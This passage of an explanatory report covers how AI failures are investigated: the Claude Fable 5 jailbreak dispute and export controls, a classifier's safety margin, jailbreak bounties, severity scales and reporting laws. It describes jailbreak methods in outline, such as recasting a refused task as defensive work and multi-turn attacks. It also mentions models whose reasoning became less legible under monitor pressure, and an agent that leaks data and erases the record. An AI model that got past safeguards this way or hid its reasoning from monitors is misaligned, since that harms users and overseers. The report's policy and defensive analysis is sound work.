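If xAI had hidden Grok 4's trace, Willison would have seen a one-word answer and no sign of the search behind it. OpenAI does hide traces and shows at most a summary, which may omit the detail that explains a failure. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in AI must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

Publishing traces could also make them less informative. A company embarrassed by its model's reasoning might train the model to write more presentable traces, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes models whose reasoning became less informative after training directly pressured it to satisfy a monitor. Giving full traces to trusted investigators after a serious incident would avoid much of this problem, but it would not help ordinary users who notice something odd, like the people who first spotted Grok's searches.

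Keeping logs longer helps investigators but increases the risk to users' privacy. Conversations with chatbots can include medical problems, business secrets and details about people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's transcript of the switch to Russian carries a warning about suicide and self-harm, and few people would want a company to store a conversation like that indefinitely. A short retention period, such as Anthropic's 30 days for Claude Fable 5, limits this risk.

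Providers can keep different records for different lengths of time. Records of changes to prompts, software and models usually contain no customer conversations, so a provider could keep them for years with little risk to privacy. Such records would have been enough to identify the prompt change behind Grok's replies about South Africa. But diagnosing a jailbreak spread over 20 messages requires the conversation itself.

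Asking for consent gives users more control but may bias the evidence, because someone planning to misuse a chatbot has good reason to refuse. To test its tool on real conversations, Anthropic used Claude transcripts from people who had agreed to let it train on their data. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page links to a dataset for independent researchers who study how people use Claude, but explaining a particular failure still requires the log of that conversation.

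Removing names and personal details from stored logs reduces the harm if they leak, but it can also remove the text that caused a failure. Grok's posts about Musk in August 2026 repeated text from users' profiles, so investigators could not have reproduced the posts from a log without the profile text.

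## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of the model. The government had never before used such controls to restrict an AI model that the public was already using. Fable 5 stayed offline for almost three weeks while Anthropic and the government argued about how serious the jailbreak was. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what each side chose to disclose, leaked letters and unnamed sources, whereas anyone could read the posts in the Grok cases.

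### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both products use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to the public, so its safeguards had to block access to the model's full hacking abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

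*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the next few days. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. This version comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so it is unclear who started the testing.

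The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" (News Times, 2026, quoting a Bloomberg report), wherever located. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as exporting it, so the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became public.

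The two sides disagree about the phone calls that came before the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". Sacks opens the post, as reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), by saying he is relaying what he believes after talking to people inside and outside government. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The source said Anthropic got no details in the first call, only a demand to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. White House officials, however, told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic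 to work with them.

Both accounts could be partly true. Politico also reported that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. Officials who wanted the model offline may have taken this as a refusal, while Anthropic thought it was still discussing the facts.

### The dispute over severity

The bypass was to present the request as an ordinary defensive task, which got Fable 5 to do security work it had refused. The two sides drew very different conclusions from this.

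In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. According to Bloomberg, the letter did not explain why this risk made the restrictions necessary. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Fox Business, citing administration officials, reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Nolan notes that an official also told Axios that rival models did not pose the same risk because they had not reached Mythos's level.

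Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence the government had for this. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic argued on 12 June that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but said the government had supplied only "verbal evidence". On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from its first statement.

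By then Anthropic had tested other models on the same material and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do if other people used it. If researchers try a technique only on easy tasks, weaker models will match the results whether or not the technique also works on hard tasks. A better test would apply the technique to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe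 a test of this kind. Its comparisons also don't cover whatever the five other companies found, although it said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with a harmful result.

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of security flaws, wrote the most detailed outside assessment after Anthropic gave her the research paper to read. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing repairs. Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Defenders have to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and she thinks developers cannot remove a model's ability to do this without making it worse at defence.

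Her description is compatible with Anthropic's mention of exploit code, because a script that checks a repair often has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop. The same script can serve a defender or an attacker. Her claim that there was no bypass is less convincing. Fable 5 refused the work in one form and did it in another, and this was work that Anthropic meant its safeguards to block. By the usual definition that is a jailbreak, even if the result was harmless.

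More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". The signatories use such models at work, so their opinion on that point is useful. It is less useful for judging Amazon's findings because, as Moussouris notes, her colleagues had not read the paper.

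CNAS still described the severity as contested on 26 June. Its account of the calls is closer to the administration's, since CNAS says the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. But it argues that jailbreaks are unavoidable and that the government should base its response on how much risk each one poses. It proposes that officials first reproduce a reported attack, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models.

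The two sides disagreed largely because the administration was concerned about the abilities behind the safeguard, while Anthropic judged the bypass by the output it produced. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's view that this particular bypass was minor. The company named the models it had tested, and the one outside expert known to have read the paper agreed that the work was routine, though Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and chose the expert. The claim that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities comes from officials who published no test results.

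### The safety margin

Anthropic says the bypass did little harm because of the safety margin it had built into Fable 5's classifiers. A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger and blocks everything above a threshold *t*. Suppose also that truly harmful requests score at least 80, and that someone finds a way of phrasing requests that lowers every score by *d* points. The requests that newly get through are those whose original scores lie between

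*t* and *t* + *d*.

If the classifier's threshold is 75 and the trick lowers a request's score by 20 points, requests that used to score between 75 and 95 now pass, and many of them are harmful. If the threshold is 40, the same trick lets through only requests that used to score between 40 and 60, which were probably harmless. The range from 40 to 80 is the safety margin, and the lower threshold also blocks legitimate questions that score in that range.

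The margin works only against tricks with a limited effect. If a classifier gives a dangerous request a score of 5, no practical threshold will stop the request. Mismatched generalization could cause such an error.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of bypass by how far they reach:

| Bypass | What gets through | Anthropic's view of the severity | Reported in Fable 5 by 30 June, according to Anthropic |
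|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones | Very unlikely to cause harm | Yes, including Amazon's |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Usually low to moderate | No |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | Most serious | No, but testing continued |

Amazon's technique does not fit the first row as neatly as Anthropic suggests. Anthropic's diagram lists finding security vulnerabilities as an ambiguous request, which lies beyond the safety margin and closer to clear harm. The technique got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, and demonstrating an exploit seems a step further. Anthropic calls the behaviour a "borderline case" but also describes it as routine defensive work. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak, which got answers to single questions about exploiting vulnerabilities, is even harder to call minor.

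This difference affects how a developer should respond. If a bypass reaches only the margin, the safeguard has partly worked, because the margin is there to absorb such failures. A developer can address a narrow harmful bypass by blocking one kind of request, but that does little against a universal one.

### The replacement classifier and the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend after the order, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. It was unclear what would satisfy the government. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

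The government made its first concession on 26 June, when it let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. The order had affected users including the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). He also kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, when Anthropic restored access after the government withdrew the controls on 30 June.

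Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic had trained specifically on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure does not measure how well the classifier stops other jailbreaks. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8.

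Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the new classifier probably does little to keep that information from attackers. Its main security benefit is to make it harder to build on the technique to reach abilities that only the stronger model has.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do this kind of work every day. She argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so those that most need help will get a weaker model while attackers turn to unrestricted ones. She gives no figures, and Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so it is hard to judge whether the extra protection justified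 blocking them. Anthropic promised to reduce the false positives over the following weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company adjusted its safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

Anthropic is the only public source for the US testers' verdict. It says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Amazon's researchers had bypassed the old ones. The praise could still be accurate, since a strong safeguard can have a minor flaw, but if the testers did agree, the shutdown is harder to explain.

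Lutnick's statement refers to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, which implies that something had changed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Besides the classifier, Anthropic had offered the government earlier access to new models and had begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Anthropic also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

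### Evidence, authority and speed

The government did not publish the order or the technical findings behind it. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

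S&P Global (2026) describes a congressional hearing in July at which Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He did not explain how an assessment by CAISI had supported the order. That question matters more because CAISI's verdict was favourable, according to Anthropic, though CAISI may have reached it only after the order, during the two weeks of joint review.

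Kessler also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the decision. Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters do not need their formal approval. This lets the government act within hours, but fewer people check the evidence.

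It is unclear whether the law allows this use of export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the rules govern transfers of sensitive technology, whereas Lutnick applied them to the use of a model. A person who chats with Fable 5 receives text, not a copy of the model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The government withdrew the controls after 18 days, which left the question open.

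Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process set out in law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, made a similar argument to CyberScoop and questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. If that is right, Amazon's report may have triggered a decision that parts of the government already wanted.

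Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. They could not rule out that the bypass had opened Mythos's full abilities, and if it had, every day of waiting could have helped attackers. But a basic check need not have taken long. Anthropic reported on the evening of the order that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Government testers could have tried to reproduce that result over the weekend and then decided whether to keep the model offline.

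The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it also cut off American users because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Companies could also become less open about jailbreak reports if they expect a minor finding to shut down a product.

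## How jailbreaks are reported and rated

Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 reached the White House before Anthropic and the government had agreed on how to judge how serious it was. For decades, software companies have had a routine for handling reports of security flaws. AI developers now use parts of that routine for jailbreaks, but they place much tighter limits on what finders may publish.

### From finder to fix

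Suppose a customer of the garden shop finds a way to phrase requests that gets the assistant to explain how to make a banned pesticide, and the same phrasing works on other dangerous subjects. The shop can't fix this because the weakness is in the developer's model, so the customer reports it privately to the developer and tells nobody else for now.

The developer first tries to reproduce the result, which requires the exact messages, the model version and the number of attempts. A technique that works only occasionally may fail every time in a short test, so a hurried engineer could wrongly dismiss the report. If the technique works, the developer rates its severity, which determines how fast the developer responds and perhaps how much it pays the finder. The developer then builds a repair and tests it against the original technique and variations. Finally, the developer or the finder may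 publish an account of the jailbreak.

For flaws in its own software, Anthropic follows this routine closely. In the May 2026 version of its public bounty policy, it promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and supports the finder's right to publish once both sides have agreed on the timing. Jailbreaks are outside the policy's scope, and Anthropic asks people to report them by email instead, with enough detail for staff to replicate the problem.

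### What developers pay for

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. The top reward was $15,000 in 2024 and $25,000 in 2025, but those rounds tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. Researchers have to apply, and those Anthropic accepts get free access to a copy of its latest guarded model.

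Anyone else who finds a universal jailbreak for biological threats can report it using the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, which doesn't mention payment. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also accepted reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that excludes jailbreaks. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful, if they work at least half the time. For jailbreaks, OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular dangers. In the biological one, it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and limited the scope to GPT-5.6 after 27 July 2026. An earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, required one prompt that got answers to all five test questions from a fresh chat without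 setting off moderation.

Google does not pay for jailbreaks either, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google pays up to $20,000 for other AI flaws, and pays the most for attacks that make its systems take harmful actions or leak users' data.

| Channel | What it accepts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 |
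| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Potential cyber jailbreaks | No amount announced at launch |
| Anthropic, email | Any jailbreak or safety problem | None offered |
| OpenAI, biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, from accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Hijacked agents and some other abuse, but not jailbreaks | $250 minimum |
| Google, AI bounty | Harmful actions and data leaks, but not jailbreaks | Up to $20,000 |

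Someone who finds a narrow jailbreak, such as one for writing fraudulent letters, will therefore usually earn nothing. The forum post quotes OpenAI's explanation that disallowed content is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Paying for every rude or mildly improper answer would also overwhelm the staff who check reports. An agent hijacking, by contrast, has a clear victim and often a specific fix, such as removing a permission.

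The post argues that the programmes are still too narrow, and it objects in particular to OpenAI's 50% threshold. The objection is a good one, because someone who plants an injection on a popular web page gets many attempts with no extra effort, and even an injection that rarely works can still harm some users. The threshold makes reports easier to reproduce, but asking for the success rate over 100 runs would do the same without excluding rarer failures.

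When the post appeared, OpenAI's public programme had rewarded only six reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was the $250 minimum. The best guess in the post is that the systems were already fairly robust. Low awareness of the programme or strict judging could also explain the figures, and OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects or why.

### Legal protection and the right to publish

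Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that outsiders who find flaws in AI systems lack the reporting channels and protection that software researchers have built up. They want a standard report form, rules of conduct for those who submit reports, and disclosure programmes run by developers with a broad scope and a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. They also propose shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected, because a jailbreak found in one company's model often works on another's.

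Existing promises of legal protection cover jailbreaks poorly. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) contains a safe harbour for research that follows the policy, but lists "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" among its exclusions. It also invites emailed reports of jailbreaks. It is unclear whether someone who jailbreaks Claude to write such a report has any protection. Anthropic's 2026 bounty policy is unclear on the same point. Both policies let Anthropic alone decide who acted in good faith, and in both Anthropic promises only to refrain from legal action, so a researcher could still lose an account.

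A broader safe harbour might protect people who misuse a model and claim it was research when caught. Software policies limit this risk by forbidding researchers to exploit a flaw more than they need to prove it exists. That rule is harder to apply to a jailbreak, since the proof is often the harmful answer itself. Developers could supply test questions whose answers are recognisable but not dangerous, or accept a partial answer as proof.

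Jailbreak reporting differs most from software flaw reporting in what participants may publish. Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need consent to describe any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's non-disclosure terms for the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

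Anthropic gives other companies much less time when it finds flaws in their software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before it publishes from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The shorter deadlines apply in 2027. Anthropic chose them because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Other people can rediscover jailbreaks too, especially now that the UK AI Security Institute has automated part of the search. By that reasoning, an indefinite ban on publication protects users less than it appears to.

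Jailbreaks arguably still warrant different treatment from software flaws. A description of a software flaw is of little use against users who have installed the patch. But a repaired model may remain vulnerable to a reworded version of the same technique, as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023, and other companies' models may not have been repaired at all. Publishing a jailbreak's text also lets people with no skill use it immediately. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI tests, deals with this by describing its methods in enough detail for scientific scrutiny but not enough to help attackers much.

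Keeping jailbreaks secret from the public is easier to defend than keeping them secret from other developers. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asks people who find a software flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them, and says it will never try to restrict such reports. But the agreement for its jailbreak bounty, read literally, forbids participants from warning OpenAI that the same technique works on ChatGPT. In May 2026, Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected to a similar restriction on companies using Claude Mythos to look for software flaws. He wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

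A reasonable compromise would let people who find a jailbreak report it privately to every affected developer straight away. After a fixed period, they could publish the type of weakness, its severity and whether the repair held, but leave out the prompt's wording. Outsiders could then check a company's claims against the published details without attackers getting a working prompt.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

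Anthropic published its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks in July 2026. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, which run from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

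- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that needs an expert to separate the good answers from the bad scores lower.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
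- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

If the capability gain is 0, the rater stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

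Raters may raise the computed level but never lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, because no repair is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known weakness. This rule stops a company from calculating a high score and then arguing it down, but the company can still choose low scores on the axes, so it matters who does the rating.

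#### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs used to keep records of their activity. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw, and rates the jailbreak at different times.

The capability gain is large, assuming that no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021. The rating also depends on the other three axes. If the technique finds only Log4Shell, its breadth is 0, which lowers the total. The floor rule still allows a higher level, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for raising it.

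Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output gives attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools provide. Its capability gain is therefore 0 and its level is CJS-0.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is a sensible way to decide how urgently to repair it. It would also probably have put Amazon's finding at or near the bottom of the scale, since Anthropic found that many weaker models could match the output. The scale so favours Anthropic's side of the argument about Fable 5, in which officials worried about the abilities behind the safeguard.

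The baseline also becomes a problem as AI improves. If several companies' models can all do something dangerous, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little, and each company can cite the others' models as evidence of this. Every jailbreak might then get a low rating even as the total danger grows. The draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" as part of the baseline but does not specify whether these include what other models do only when jailbroken.

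Discoverability also makes the rating depend on whether the finder keeps the technique secret. The score rises once somebody posts it, although the model has not changed, so developers would need to rate it again after a leak.

### Other ways of scoring

A few days earlier, CNAS had proposed its own four axes for the US government to use. Universality is close to Anthropic's breadth. Unlocks measures how dangerous the output is and, like Anthropic's capability gain, gives a low rating to abilities that are already available. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth measures whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent, and it has no direct equivalent in the CJS scale. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Fable 5 would have progressed along this axis, because the institute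 first developed it for single questions and then extended it to multi-step agent tasks.

CNAS wants the Commerce Department's AI testers and the National Security Agency to take in reports, share them across government and decide when to authorise publication. The response would depend on the severity rating and could be a patch, identity checks or, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. CNAS gives no formula for combining the four axes, so two officials could agree on all of them and still choose different responses.

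0DIN, an independent bounty programme that covers several companies' models, does have a formula. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* page calculates a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.30 × *RT* + 0.30 × *FD*).

Here *BV* is the share of companies affected, *BM* the share of models, *RT* the share of test subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and *FD* the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 if it affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and has a fidelity of 80%.

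Consider a technique that breaks only one model, but works on it perfectly for every subject. With the same five companies and ten models, its score is

10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 1) = 6.65.

It ranks below 0DIN's example even if the one model it works on is the most dangerous in the world. The formula measures how far a technique spreads, which is useful to a bounty programme that has to warn several companies. It doesn't measure how much harm the answers could do, so a 0DIN score cannot replace a CJS level.

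| What the system rates | CJS | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Unlocks | Not scored |
| Range of requests | Breadth | Universality | Adaptability, 30% |
| Performance on long tasks | Not scored separately | Depth | Not scored |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly in diffusion | Not scored |
| How available it is | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not scored |
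| Companies and models affected | Not scored | Checked, but not an axis | 40% |
| Quality of the answers | Part of capability gain | Not scored separately | Fidelity, 30% |

All three systems rate a technique and take little account of the product it is used on. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) makes this its main criticism of the CJS scale. The same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. The newsletter draws on experience with CVSS, the 0-to-10 score for software flaws that Anthropic used as its template. For years US agencies had to set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The government has since replaced that requirement with a decision procedure that takes such facts into account.

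*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (July 2026) grades an attack on an agent by the worst action the agent took, from level 0, where it does only what its user wanted, to level 6. At level 6, for example, an agent sends private material to an outsider and then deletes the record of sending it. Software computes the grade from the log of actions. In one test, a defence with an attack success rate of zero still let the agent leak information across a boundary. AI judges mostly agreed with the computed grades but tended to miss chains of actions that grew worse step by step, so the software check remains useful.

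Resilient Cyber would also like an independent body to maintain the scale, because developers should not control the standard for rating their own failures. It suggests merging the CJS scale with AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI flaws from the security organisation OWASP, which had reached version 0.8. (The newsletter's writer is a founding member of AIVSS, whose other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and the National Security Agency.)

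Adoption is hard to judge. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped draft the CJS scale, but it is unclear whether any of them uses it to rate jailbreaks of its own models. 0DIN announced that its scoring software now works with testing tools from NVIDIA and Microsoft, but the code that connects them is part of 0DIN's own package, so it is weak evidence that either company uses the score.

### What incident databases count

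Public databases of AI incidents may not show how often jailbreaks cause harm. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, and groups them by event. Each entry has a date, a description, links to the reports and the names of those who allegedly built the system, used it or suffered harm. If a later event has the same causes, harms and system, editors can add it to the first entry as a "variant" instead of counting it separately.

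The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* covers an October 2025 NBC News investigation in which reporters used a publicly known jailbreak to get instructions for weapons from four OpenAI models. The entry lists public safety and the general public among the parties allegedly harmed, although it describes a test by journalists, not an attack. An automated classification puts the event under malicious actors but also marks it as unintentional and caused by the AI. Anyone using these fields to count incidents would therefore count the reporters' deliberate test as an accident.

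The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that links news articles to entries. It labels each entry an incident, which broadly means it has caused harm, or a hazard, which means it could. Software writes each entry's summary and the reasons for its label. The entry *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* describes a demonstration by the security company NeuralTrust, which used several turns of conversation to get GPT-5 to explain how to make a petrol bomb. The monitor labels this an incident because the model produced harmful content, although the entry doesn't mention anyone using the instructions.

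Another entry, OECD's *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability*, summarises research showing that many chatbots are easy to jailbreak. It does not concern a particular event, but the generated explanation describes the result as "a realized harm, not just a potential one". By the ordinary meaning of the words, both entries are at most hazards.

A rising count could therefore mean that more people are being harmed, that researchers are publishing more demonstrations, or that newspapers are covering them more. Merging repeated events into one entry lowers the count. Jailbreaks reported under a non-disclosure agreement do not appear, so a company that moves researchers into a private bounty may seem to have fewer failures. The databases are useful for finding cases to investigate, but a trend in their totals is poor evidence of a trend in harm.

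### Legal duties to report

Three laws require developers of the most powerful models to report certain events to a public authority. All three mainly cover events that involve harm or loss of control over a model, and an ordinary jailbreak involves neither.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
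| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

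Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak that someone used to disable a hospital's computers would qualify, but not one that produced a recipe nobody followed. The clause on fundamental rights is the least predictable, since it might cover a jailbroken chatbot that unlawfully disclosed personal data. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on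 the harm.

(Article 73 of the Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A general chatbot usually falls outside it, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems.)

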